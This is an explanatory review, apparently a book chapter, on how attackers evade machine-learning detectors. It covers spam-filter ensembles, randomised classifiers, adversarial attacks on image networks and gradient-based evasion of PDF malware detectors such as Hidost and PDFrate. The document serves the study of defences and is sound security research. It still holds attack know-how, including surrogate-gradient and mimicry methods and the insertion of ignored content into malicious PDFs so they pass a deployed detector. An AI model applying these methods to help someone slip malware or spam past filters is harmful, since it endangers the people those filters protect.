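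When the attacker could switch off one feature, the single classifier missed about 70% of the spam, while the ensembles missed between 35% and 45%. On average, an attacker had to change up to twice as many features to evade the ensembles. Without an attack, the single classifier caught more spam and blocked less legitimate mail. It did two to three times better by Biggio and colleagues' own measure, which counts each percentage point of false positives as heavily as 100 points of false negatives, although they call its advantage slight. They did not repeat the attack with the single classifier's threshold lowered so that it blocked as much legitimate mail as the ensembles. The ensembles may therefore be harder to evade partly because they filter more strictly, as in the small example.

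This attack, too, was simulated by changing feature values rather than real messages. Nine of SpamAssassin's tests correspond to nine ranges of the text classifier's output, so a message that leaves one range must enter another. The simulated attacker could switch off one of these tests without switching on another, which is impossible with a real message. The simulation also counted every change equally, although removing a suspicious header line and getting a text classifier to label a message as legitimate can take very different amounts of work.

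### Even weights and the ways to get them

A designer can also make a single filter take more changes to evade. In *Feature Weighting for Improved Classifier Robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) recommended spreading a linear classifier's weight as evenly as possible. If the six signs in the example each weigh 1.5, the full spam message still scores 9. Removing three signs leaves 4.5, so the spammer needs a fourth change. This filter accepts the legitimate message with two weak signs, which scores 3.

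The k heaviest of n weights make up at least k/n of the total, and exactly k/n only when all the weights are equal. For a message that shows every sign, equal weights therefore maximize the number of signs the attacker must remove, given a fixed total and threshold. Dekel and Shamir's penalty on the largest weight serves the same purpose.

Even weights discard real differences in how strongly the signs indicate spam. A spam message that shows only the strongest sign and one weak sign scored 4 under the original weights, and the filter blocked it. With even weights it scores 3 and passes. The designer gives up some accuracy on ordinary spam to make deliberate evasion harder.

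One of Kolcz and Teo's methods, averaging, gets more even weights from an ensemble. It trains L linear classifiers, each on a random selection of the features, and averages their weights:

wᵢ = (1/L) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature i in classifier j, or zero if that classifier didn't use the feature. If "pills" and "tablets" carry much the same information, a classifier that sees both may rely almost entirely on "pills". One that never sees "pills" has to learn from "tablets". After averaging, both words carry some weight. The result is still a single linear filter, so it runs as fast as before and only the training takes longer.

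Averaging is nearly the same as the random subspace method, a standard way of building ensembles. Bagging, another standard method, gives every classifier all the features but a different sample of the training messages, drawn with replacement so that some messages appear twice and others not at all. Designers normally use these methods to improve accuracy. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, asked whether the methods also produce more even weights and so make spam filters harder to evade.

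To measure evenness, the researchers first calculated F(k), the share of the total absolute weight that the k heaviest features carry, and from it

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − Σₖ F(k)]

E is 1 when all n weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight. The weights 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an E of 0.71.

In a fuller set of experiments published the same year, they again used the TREC 2007 messages. They built text filters with 20,000 words and filters based on 549 SpamAssassin tests, and trained each kind with logistic regression and with a support vector machine. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. In the strongest attack, the spammer knew all the weights and changed the heaviest features first. The table shows how each method affected the filters' performance under this attack.

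| Filter | Bagging | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | Harder to evade | Slightly harder, except with five members |
| Words, support vector machine | Harder to evade | No improvement |
| SpamAssassin tests, both kinds | About the same | Harder in nearly every setting |

Neither method helped in every case. The random subspace method made the weights somewhat more even in some of the word filters that used a support vector machine, but those filters were no harder to evade when the attacker knew the weights. It did help on SpamAssassin's tests, but it often reduced the filter's accuracy, sometimes by a lot, when nobody was attacking.

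Biggio and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how evenly a filter spreads its weights. Among SpamAssassin's tests, only the nine based on the text classifier separate spam from legitimate mail very well, so a filter trained on all the tests gives those nine most of the weight. The random subspace method leaves some of the nine out of many members, which then have to use the other tests. Bagging trains every member with all nine and so changes little. In the word filters, the weights were more even from the start, and bagging worked slightly better.

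SpamAssassin's developers were already adjusting its learned weights by hand because they didn't trust the learning algorithm to produce reliable ones. The resulting default weights were much more even than any the researchers' methods produced, and less accurate on unaltered mail than the single trained filters. Under the strongest attack, they held up much better than the learned weights, although filters built with random subspaces matched or beat them once the attacker could change many features.

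The attacker's knowledge mattered more than the choice of ensemble. For the word filters based on logistic regression, the researchers averaged the share of spam caught over all false-positive rates up to 10%. A spammer who knew the weights could lower this average to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message. A spammer with a partly wrong ranking of the words needed to change more than 60, and one who picked words at random needed more than 400.

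These experiments also changed only the feature values. For a word filter, this matters mainly where the attack removed words, since the remaining text might no longer work as an advertisement. Counting changes can also overstate the benefit of spreading weight evenly across features, because a spammer who can paste in 40 innocent words as easily as 20 is barely hindered when evasion takes twice as many.

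### Treating disagreement as a warning

A vote throws information away, since six votes against five and eleven against none lead to the same verdict. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, used the size of the majority to detect evasion. They worked with PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF documents. PDFrate is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the training data and features. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", their measure of agreement is

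agreement = 2 |v − ½|

The agreement score is 1 when the trees are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly divided. With a cutoff of 0.5, a document that gets between a quarter and three quarters of the votes is labeled "uncertain".

The trees agreed strongly on the vast majority of documents from a real network. Most evasion attempts were classified as uncertain, including nine kinds of mimicry from two earlier studies. Smutz and Stavrou found that giving the trees different features was the most important factor. An attacker who changes the features that matter most to one tree may leave another unaffected, and the split vote reveals the attack. They also extended the idea to support vector machines, where it weakened gradient attacks.

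An uncertain verdict is useful only if somebody can then examine the document in another way, for example by opening it in a protected environment. The mimicry attacks that Smutz and Stavrou borrowed also came from studies that predated the rule. They were designed to get a document classified as harmless, which requires keeping the votes for "malicious" below half. An attacker who knows about the uncertain range has to keep them below a quarter. That is harder, but results from the borrowed attacks don't measure how much harder.

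*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) presents two ways to evade random forests, whose scores move in steps and so have no slope for a gradient attack to follow. The first uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the smallest change that evades the whole set of trees. The second is faster and calculates how the score changes when each feature changes slightly. In tests on images of handwritten digits, random forests and another common kind of tree ensemble were both extremely easy to evade. A similar program could look for an input that gets less than a quarter of the votes. Digits are an easier target than PDF files, however, because an altered document must still open and carry out the attack.

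### Attacking all the members together

Splitting signs between classifiers made evasion take 2 + 2 = 4 changes because no sign belonged to both groups. When several classifiers read the same input, one change may fool more than one of them, and the costs need not add up. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, looks for such changes. If every member has a score with a slope, the attacker can try to

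minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖ + c Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

where ℓⱼ is large when member j still resists and small once it gives the verdict the attacker wants, and c balances success against the size of the change. Adding a member adds one more term to the sum.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, tried this kind of attack on three combined defences for neural networks that classify pictures. The first compares the network's output on a picture with its outputs on simplified copies, made by reducing the number of colours or smoothing the picture. The second combines a general network with networks specialised in particular sets of classes, and flags pictures as suspect when the networks disagree. The third combines three independently developed detectors of altered pictures.

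The adaptive attack defeated all three defences with small changes to the pictures themselves. The second treated disagreement among its members as a warning, much as Smutz and Stavrou had done, so the attacker found pictures on which the members agreed on a wrong answer. The third is particularly relevant to designers who hope unrelated weaknesses will cancel out, because its detectors had different origins and still failed together.

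Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made a more elaborate attempt in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. Their system shows a network several versions of the same picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. The combining rule prevents any one prediction from deciding the result through high confidence alone. They reported that, without training on altered pictures, the system still classified about 48% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

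Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the system was still vulnerable. Its combining rule and the random noise it adds to inputs made its gradients unreliable, so AutoAttack often searched in the wrong direction. An attack adapted to the defence, with the same limit on changes to the input, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to below 15%.

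## Choosing the classifier at random

An adaptive attack on an ensemble depends on knowing how its members will respond. Some designers have tried to deny attackers this knowledge by choosing part of the decision rule at random. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a defender could randomise the position of the boundary between malicious and legitimate inputs. Anagram, an intrusion detector introduced the same year as a successor to PAYL, records which runs of several bytes occur in normal traffic. Its randomised version splits each packet into parts using a secret random pattern and scores the parts separately, so an attacker who pads an exploit with normal-looking bytes doesn't know where to put the padding.

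In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) expressed the suggestion mathematically and tested it on a spam filter.

### Two boundaries and one spammer

They started from the game of Dalvi and colleagues, in which a spammer weighs the gain from an accepted message against the cost of disguising it. If the filter picks its boundary at random, the spammer can only work with an average. Changing message x into x′ is then worth

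P(accepted | x′) × G − W(x, x′)

where G is the gain from getting the message accepted, W is the cost of the change, and P is the probability that the filter picks a boundary that accepts x′.

In their example, G is 5 and the filter chooses with equal probability between a lenient boundary, which costs 3 to cross, and a strict one, which costs 6. A message that gets past the strict boundary also gets past the lenient one.

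| What the spammer knows | No change | Change costing 3 | Change costing 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient boundary is in use | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| The strict boundary is in use | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Each boundary is equally likely | 0 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

A spammer who knows the filter is using the lenient boundary makes the smaller change and gains 2. One who doesn't know which boundary it is using expects a loss from either change, so they send the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

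A spammer who has to guess which boundary is in use will generally undervalue the changes that would get past it and overvalue those that wouldn't, so some of their choices will be too cautious and others too risky. Biggio and colleagues concluded that randomising makes a classifier harder to evade.

However, their argument compares a spammer who guesses with one who knows every draw, not the mixture with the best single filter. In the example, the strict boundary alone would also deter the spammer, even if the spammer knew it. The reason to mix is that a strict boundary will usually block more legitimate mail. If the filter uses the strict boundary with probability q, the cheap change is worth 5(1 − q) − 3, which is negative when q is above 0.4. A filter that is strict a little over 40% of the time therefore deters this spammer as well as one that is always strict.

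The deterrent also depends on the spammer's gain. If an accepted message is worth 7 instead of 5, the cheaper change earns a net 0.5 under the even mixture and the more expensive one earns a net 1, so the spammer pays 6 for the latter and gets every message through.

### A hundred sets of weights

Biggio and colleagues ran their experiment on the TREC 2007 mail, using SpamAssassin with all 619 of its rules. They trained its text classifier on the earliest 10,000 messages. From the next 10,000, they drew 100 random samples of 1,000 messages and trained a linear support vector machine on each, which gave them 100 different sets of weights for the rules. They tested the filters on the remaining 55,419 messages.

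The spammer again gained 5 for each accepted message and lost 1 for each point they took off a rule's score. In one version of the attack, the spammer knew which set of weights was in use. In the other, they knew only the 100 possible sets and that each was equally likely. The table gives averages over the 100 sets, with SpamAssassin's default weights for comparison.

| Weights | Attack | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
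|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 9.78% | 0.15% |
| Learned | None | 0.97% | 0.69% |
| Learned | Spammer knows the set in use | 19.55% | 0.69% |
| Learned | Spammer knows only the 100 candidates | 11.21% | 0.69% |

Hiding the choice of weights cut the missed spam by more than two fifths. Mixing also did better than a single filter would have. When the spammer knew the weights, the standard deviation across the 100 sets was 2.56 percentage points, so even a set two standard deviations better than average would have missed about 14.4% of the spam, which is more than mixing missed.

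The experiment didn't test the default weights against the attack. Those weights held up much better than learned weights in the researchers' 2010 tests, so a randomised set of learned weights may be no improvement on the filter as its developers supplied it. The reported utilities don't help to settle this. The spammer's utilities are five times the share of missed spam, with no costs deducted, and most of the filter's utilities exceed 1, the highest average that the stated rewards allow.

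As in their 2009 experiment, the researchers lowered rule scores instead of altering messages, which favours the attacker. They also thought their results understated the filter's performance, because a real spammer would have to estimate the 100 candidates. But their spammer sent each message only once and learned nothing from the outcome.

### Probing and retrying

If a spammer can see which messages get through, their options depend on how often the filter's owner draws a set of weights. If the owner draws one set and keeps it, the filter is an ordinary linear classifier with secret weights, which the spammer can probe with membership queries. Knowing the 100 candidate sets makes this easier, because a test message that half of the remaining candidates would accept rules out half of them whether or not it gets through. If the spammer can find such messages, seven are enough to identify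 the set in use, since 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100. In the example with two boundaries, one test is enough. If a message with the easier change gets through, the spammer can use that change for the whole campaign.

Choosing the classifier at random again for every message prevents this, but it lets the attacker try again. A disguised message with a 50% chance of passing on each try gets through at least once in three independent tries with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

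Whether the spammer gains by retrying depends on what the cost of 3 represents. If the disguise weakens the advertisement, the cost applies to every copy, and the spammer loses 0.5 on average each time. If the cost is the effort of devising the disguise, it applies only once. Three tries at delivering one message are then worth 0.875 × 5 − 3 = 1.375, so the spammer who gave up in the original example would go ahead. An intruder can't retry as freely, because a failed attempt may raise an alarm and lead somebody to investigate.

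Random choice also affects honest senders, whose mail is blocked at the average rate of the filters in the mixture. If one filter blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail and another blocks 0.9%, an even mixture blocks 0.5%. Biggio and colleagues warned that the accuracy lost through too much randomness could outweigh the secrecy gained. They trained on samples of 1,000 messages to balance the spammer's uncertainty against the filters' accuracy.

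### Half and half, or not at all

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, calculated how much uncertainty a mixture creates. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a single classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its outputs can efficiently learn a close copy. The copy is accurate on typical inputs but may be wrong about unusual ones, such as disguised spam, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attacker can find a good disguise.

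A mixture is harder to copy because it can give different verdicts on the same input. Suppose two filters disagree on a share Δ of all inputs, and the defender uses one of them with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The attacker's best copy then differs from the mixture's verdicts at a rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If two filters disagree on 10% of mail and the defender chooses between them with equal probability for each message, the attacker's copy will be wrong about the filter's decision 5% of the time. Two accurate filters can't disagree often, because one of them is wrong whenever they do.

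Vorobeychik and Li saw this effect on the Enron mail. They divided the features into two sets, trained a filter on each and chose between the filters at random. This made copying the classifier less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the filters were trained on more mail and became more alike.

They then looked for the best value of p. In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that certainly evades one filter and evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. The defender does best by using each filter half the time, regardless of the filters' accuracy, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If the filters disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 100% against a single filter. Under this formula, the defender does better with inaccurate filters because they disagree more, a strategy that Vorobeychik and Li call "clearly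 unreasonable in practice".

The 95% figure depends on the assumption that a disguised message fools the other filter as often as the two filters agree on ordinary mail. A disguise made for one filter could fool another much more or much less often than that. If the attacker can find an input that evades both filters, choosing between them at random gives no protection. Vorobeychik and Li found that, against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should usually use the more accurate filter.

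### Random thresholds

The choice between an even mixture and no mixture comes from a model that ignores how attacks differ in value. Dritsoula and colleagues included these differences in their model and computed its Nash equilibria. The attacker chooses an attack with reward r and keeps the reward even if detected, but then incurs a penalty c. The defender also incurs a loss from false alarms about ordinary users, whose behaviour follows a known distribution.

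A fixed threshold is rarely stable in this game, because the attacker would stay just below it and the defender would then want to lower it. At equilibrium, the defender draws a threshold at random and flags any activity that would earn an attacker at least that much.

The probabilities follow from the requirement that the attacker has no reason to prefer one attack to another within the range they use. If π(r) is the probability of detecting an attack with reward r, then r − cπ(r) must be the same throughout that range. Moving from one reward to the next higher one must therefore raise the probability of detection by

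(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c

which is the probability that the defender draws rᵢ as the threshold. In one numerical example, the attacker earns 1 for each access to a target and pays 120 if detected. Making 12 more accesses earns 12 but raises the chance of detection by 12/120, or 10%, which costs 12 on average.

The attacker randomises too, choosing each attack in the range with probability proportional to how often ordinary users behave the same way. As a result, if the defender lowers the threshold, the gain from extra detections exactly equals the loss from extra false alarms.

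With 101 possible rewards, the result means the defender needs to consider only 102 thresholds instead of 2¹⁰¹ classifiers. The equilibrium mixture also guarantees the defender a minimum average payoff whatever the attacker does, provided the model's rewards and penalties are correct. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't fit spam filters, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. It suits malicious phone apps better, since they can make money before anyone removes them.

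### Random choice among neural networks

Random defences became popular again when researchers tried to protect neural networks that classify pictures. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed random layers that alter each picture before the network classifies it. In one test, an attack called DeepFool reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, but with the random layers added, the network classified 98.3% of the same altered pictures correctly. The attacker had computed those changes on the network without the random layers. In another test, the attacker included the layers but used only one fixed random pattern. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, list this defence among the random defences that adaptive attacks later compromised.

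Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued on theoretical grounds for choosing at random among whole classifiers. They proved that if the attacker is penalized even slightly for changing inputs, no fixed classifier and fixed attack form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker moves only the inputs that are close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best response is to change how the classifier labels the strip beside the boundary, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack. Pinot and colleagues argued that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

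Their method starts with a network that has learned from altered pictures, a process called adversarial training. It then trains a second network on pictures altered to fool the first, and picks one of the two at random for each input. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a network with adversarial training alone.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack was too weak. It followed the gradient of the two networks' average error, which can lead to a change that fools neither. Suppose the attacker can make a change of Euclidean length at most 1, and one classifier fails if feature A rises by 0.9, the other if feature B does. The average gradient points halfway between the two features, so the attack raises each by about 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Raising only A,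 by 1, would fool the first classifier and so succeed half the time.

Their own attack pushes the input towards the nearest boundary of each classifier in turn, and keeps each change unless it raises the mixture's average accuracy. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, or half that on ImageNet. The single network is the adversarially trained member of the mixture.

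| Pictures | Network design | Single network | Mixture, earlier attack | Mixture, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The partner network made the defence worse in every row. Running the earlier attack from ten random starting points didn't reveal this. The ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%, because the extra searching only found changes with a higher average error.

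Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the changes targeted one of the others. With a random choice among the three, accuracy was 43.4% under the earlier attack and 14.9% under the new one. If at least one network had classified each picture correctly, accuracy would have been at least 33.3%, so the new attack must have fooled all three networks with the same change on some pictures.

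### When mixing helps

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag found the exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier fail when it is used alone. Let R be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but cannot fool both with the same change. A mixture is more robust than either classifier alone if and only if

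R > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mixture is then half and half, and it fails at a rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − R).

For example, suppose the classifiers fail on 50% and 54% of inputs, and R is 10%. The difference is 4 percentage points, which is less than R, so mixing reduces the failure rate to 47%. If the weaker classifier fails on 65% instead, the difference is 15 percentage points, which is more than R, and the defender should use the stronger one alone.

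The condition explains why Pinot and colleagues' mixture failed. An attacker who targets the partner network can fool it on every picture, while the adversarially trained ResNet-20 fails on 54.3%. Mixing them would help only if R were above 45.7%. R is unlikely to be that high, because changes that fool one network often fool another.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the type of classifier and covers a wide range of permitted changes, so it also applies to spam filters. In the 2008 example, if the spammer may spend up to 5, the lenient boundary always fails on the message and the strict one never does. By the theorem, the filter should use the strict boundary alone. But the theorem does not account for the legitimate mail that a strict boundary blocks, which was the reason for mixing the two boundaries in that example.

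With more classifiers, the possible benefit grows. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if one sorts M classifiers from the lowest failure rate to the highest, no mixture of them can have a failure rate below the smallest of

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M

Four classifiers that each fail on half of all inputs could therefore, at best, bring the rate down to 12.5%.

Actual networks fall far short of this limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a method called BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the whole mixture so far. Under their own attack, a mixture of four ResNet-18 networks classified 52.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 48.7% for a single network. A random choice among four independently trained networks reached 51.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require the new method.

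A conventional ensemble that averaged the outputs of four networks was almost exactly as accurate under attack as the BARRE mixture, but it had to run all four networks on every picture, while the mixture ran one. Random choice has therefore been shown to need less computation than averaging, but not to resist attack better.

These accuracy figures are for an attacker who gets one try at each picture. If the system draws a new network each time, the attacker can retry as the spammer could, so the defender has to limit the number of tries or penalize failed ones.

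## Gradient attacks on PDF malware detectors and the link to adversarial examples

Designers randomise a classifier to keep attackers from knowing its decision rule. Some researchers hoped that a complicated enough rule wouldn't need secrecy, because even an attacker who knew it couldn't work out which changes would help evade it. Detectors of malicious PDF documents became the main test of this idea. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) describes PDF files as the most dangerous documents for spreading malware from 2010 to 2014, after which Office documents took their place. PDF files are also easy to alter, because the format lets anyone append material to a file.

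### Two more misses in 5,000 files

A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector, later known as Hidost, that checks which paths a file's tree contains. A path to a script that runs when the file opens suggests malice, while a path to metadata, such as the author's name, suggests a legitimate file, because malware writers tend to leave metadata out to keep their files small.

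The detector is a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to files from the training data:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the file's weight, γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and b is a constant. The detector blocks a file if g(x) is positive. Unlike a linear classifier's boundary, this one can curve around groups of similar files. In laboratory tests the detector caught 99.88% of malicious files and blocked about one legitimate file in 10,000.

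Šrndić and Laskov tested a PDF malware detector's resistance to evasion by training it on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 legitimate files and testing it on another 5,000 of each. They picked the legitimate file that the detector accepted most confidently and copied all its features into each malicious test file. The detector then missed 30 malicious files, up from 28. They called this "the strongest conceivable mimicry attack" and put its success rate at 0.025%, although two more misses in 5,000 files is 0.04%.

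The same attack reduced the accuracy of a linear support vector machine to about 50%, which Šrndić and Laskov describe as a 50% success rate. But half of the test files were legitimate and unaltered, so if the accuracy figure covers both kinds of file, nearly every malicious file evaded detection.

They admitted they had no rigorous explanation for the difference, but guessed that the important features are hard to recover because the RBF kernel's nonlinear transformation is hard to invert. They also suggested that easily explained models are easy to evade, since decision trees had been the easiest to defeat and the RBF machine was almost impossible to interpret.

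The experiment is weak evidence for either idea, because the attack suited only the linear model. In a linear classifier, adding a feature with a negative weight lowers the score by the same amount in every file, so copying the features of a legitimate document makes sense. In an RBF machine, the effect of a feature depends on what else the file contains. A malicious file that also has every feature of a legitimate one may not closely resemble either original. Biggio and Roli object that a detector's resistance to an attack not aimed at it gives no meaningful information about its security against stronger attacks that are.

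The detector also had trouble when Šrndić and Laskov ran it for ten weeks on files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. In one week it missed 37% of the malicious files. Most of the misses were 1,842 files with identical structures, which fell just on the benign side of the boundary. The detector caught another 2,595 files that differed from these only in having 11 more paths. The researchers suspected that one source had generated both groups automatically. They retrained the detector every week, and it caught such files from then on.

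### Following the slope of the score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed an attack for curved boundaries. It uses the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The attacker tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original malicious file, d measures the amount of change, and d_max is the most the attacker can afford. A score just below zero would be enough to evade the detector, but a small change to the threshold would then stop the attack. The attacker therefore pushes the score as low as possible.

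At each short step of the search, the attacker calculates the gradient and moves the file's features in the opposite direction. If the features leave the permitted region, the attacker moves them back to its edge. The search ends when further steps hardly help.

For a linear classifier the gradient is simply the list of weights, so the attack changes the most useful feature as far as possible and then turns to the next, much as a spammer adds the strongest good words first. For the RBF machine the gradient is

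∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

Moving against the gradient takes the file away from malicious training files and towards legitimate ones. Very distant files have little effect. The attacker can calculate the gradient without inverting the kernel's transformation, the step that Šrndić and Laskov thought would be hard.

A gradient is only useful where the score has a slope. Far from all the training files, the score may be nearly flat, and the training data say little about what it should be. A search can get stuck there while the detector still blocks the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

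minimise F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

where the sum covers n legitimate files, k is a measure of similarity, and λ sets the strength of the pull. They call this the mimicry component. It usually makes the attacker take a longer route, but one that is more likely to end among legitimate files.

For PDF files, the attack also kept every feature at or above its original value, because removing an object can break a document while adding one is easy. The features were keyword counts, which must be whole numbers, so the attack used the permitted change that best matched the direction of the gradient.

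An attacker who doesn't know the target classifier's discriminant function g can follow the gradient of a surrogate classifier instead. Biggio and colleagues trained their surrogate on files that were similar to the target's training data and that the target had labelled. The attack transfers if files altered to evade the surrogate also evade the target.

### A step in two dimensions

Suppose that a detector counts two keywords and has learned from only two files, a malicious one at (0, 0) and a legitimate one at (1, 4). Its score is

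g(x) = exp(−¼‖x − (0, 0)‖²) − exp(−¼‖x − (1, 4)‖²) + 0.1

The attacker's file is at (1, 0). Its squared distance is 1 from the malicious file and 16 from the legitimate one, so its score is 0.78 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.86, and the detector blocks it.

The gradient at this point is (−0.39, −0.04), so adding the first keyword lowers the score about ten times as fast as adding the second. If the features could take fractional values, a step of length 1 against the gradient would lead to (2.00, 0.09), where the score is 0.45. But the file is now moving away from the malicious example without getting closer to the legitimate one. The next three steps bring the score to 0.20, 0.11 and 0.10. Both similarities are then close to zero, so the score is little more than the constant 0.1, and a search that stops when progress becomes this slow ends with the file still blocked.

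Now suppose the attacker also subtracts 4 exp(−‖x − (1, 4)‖²/16), which pulls the file towards the legitimate example from further away. The gradient of the combined objective at the starting point is (−0.39, −0.77), so the first step adds more of the second keyword than of the first and leads to (1.45, 0.89). The detector's score there is 0.50, higher than the 0.45 the plain search reached in one step. But the second step lowers it to 0.02 and the third to −0.51, and the detector accepts the file.

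### Results on documents and digits

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate files from the web. For each of five random splits, they trained detectors on half of the files and tested them on the other half. The detectors used about 100 keyword counts and a threshold that blocked 0.5% of legitimate files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords.

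Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. RBF machines were somewhat harder to evade, but they also missed more files as the attacker added keywords. The mimicry component made evasion much more successful with one of the kernel settings tested, but slowed it against the linear machine, where the plain gradient already gave the most direct route.

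Neural networks seemed much harder to evade until the researchers added the mimicry component. The network's score was so flat around most malicious files that the plain search had almost no slope to follow. Favoring similarity to legitimate files gave the search a direction, and evasion became far more successful. The networks had seemed robust partly because the search was failing, as happened years later with image classifiers whose gradients pointed standard attacks in the wrong direction.

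An attacker with a surrogate trained on only 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the target exactly. But this attacker already knew the features and the type of classifier, and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data. The attacker also had the target label the files, although the true labels gave similar results.

The experiment altered keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues argued that an attacker could easily make files with the altered counts by adding comments or pages, but they reported no test of whether such files still carried out their attacks.

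In "Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time", Biggio and colleagues used handwritten digits to show what the mimicry component does. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 digits to tell 3 from 7, then altered a 3 until the machine classified it as a 7. They limited the total change in grey level to 5,000, about 2.5% of the maximum possible for a 28 by 28 pixel picture. The altered picture looked only slightly like a 7 without the mimicry component, but like a mixture of the two digits with it. Biggio and Roli later described the paper's digit examples as attacks on nonlinear algorithms, but the machine in this demonstration was linear. The paper's evidence that nonlinear classifiers can be evaded comes from the PDF files.

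### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and colleagues presented their PDF results as security evaluation curves, which plot a classifier's performance against the amount of change the attacker is allowed. When no change is allowed, the curve gives the ordinary test result. Suppose one detector catches 99% of unaltered malicious files but only 20% after five additions, while another catches 97% of unaltered files and 80% after five additions. The first detector does better on an ordinary test, but a designer who expects evasion might prefer the second.

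Each curve shows performance against one method of attack, and a better method can only lower it. The neural networks' curve was much worse when the attack included the mimicry component, so a designer who had seen only the curve without it would have overrated them. For the same reason, a fair comparison of two classifiers requires an attack suited to each, with the attacker given the same limits and knowledge in both cases.

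### PDFrate, a detector in public use

Šrndić and Laskov next tested whether such attacks worked on PDFrate, an online service whose model they could not inspect. PDFrate uses a random forest of 1,000 trees and scores each file by the share of trees that vote "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou, who later used split votes among the trees as a warning, had reported classification rates "well above 99%" in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012).

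In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training collection, which should have made them harder to disguise. All but three originally scored 100%. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its designers had documented 135. The attacker could change only 68, and could increase but not decrease about half of those.

The researchers inserted material that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counted. This exploited the same kind of difference in how detector and recipient interpret data that Ptacek and Newsham had found in network traffic. The researchers prepared every attack offline and submitted only the finished files. They also sent the files to Wepawet, a separate analysis service, to check that they were still malicious.

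They compared two attacks. One copied feature values from a legitimate file. The other used Biggio and colleagues' gradient method, with its mimicry component, against a surrogate model. The surrogate was an RBF support vector machine, because a random forest has no usable gradient. The table gives the median score where the paper reports it.

| What the attacker knew besides the features | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
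|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Copied features | 42% |
| Nothing more | Gradient on surrogate | 34% |
| The algorithm | Copied features | 37% |
| The training files | Gradient on surrogate | 29% |
| The algorithm and the training files | Copied features | 28% |

In every attack except the one in the top row, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%, so a detector with that threshold would have accepted them. An attacker who used the gradient method and knew only some of the features still came within about six points of one who also had the training files and the algorithm.

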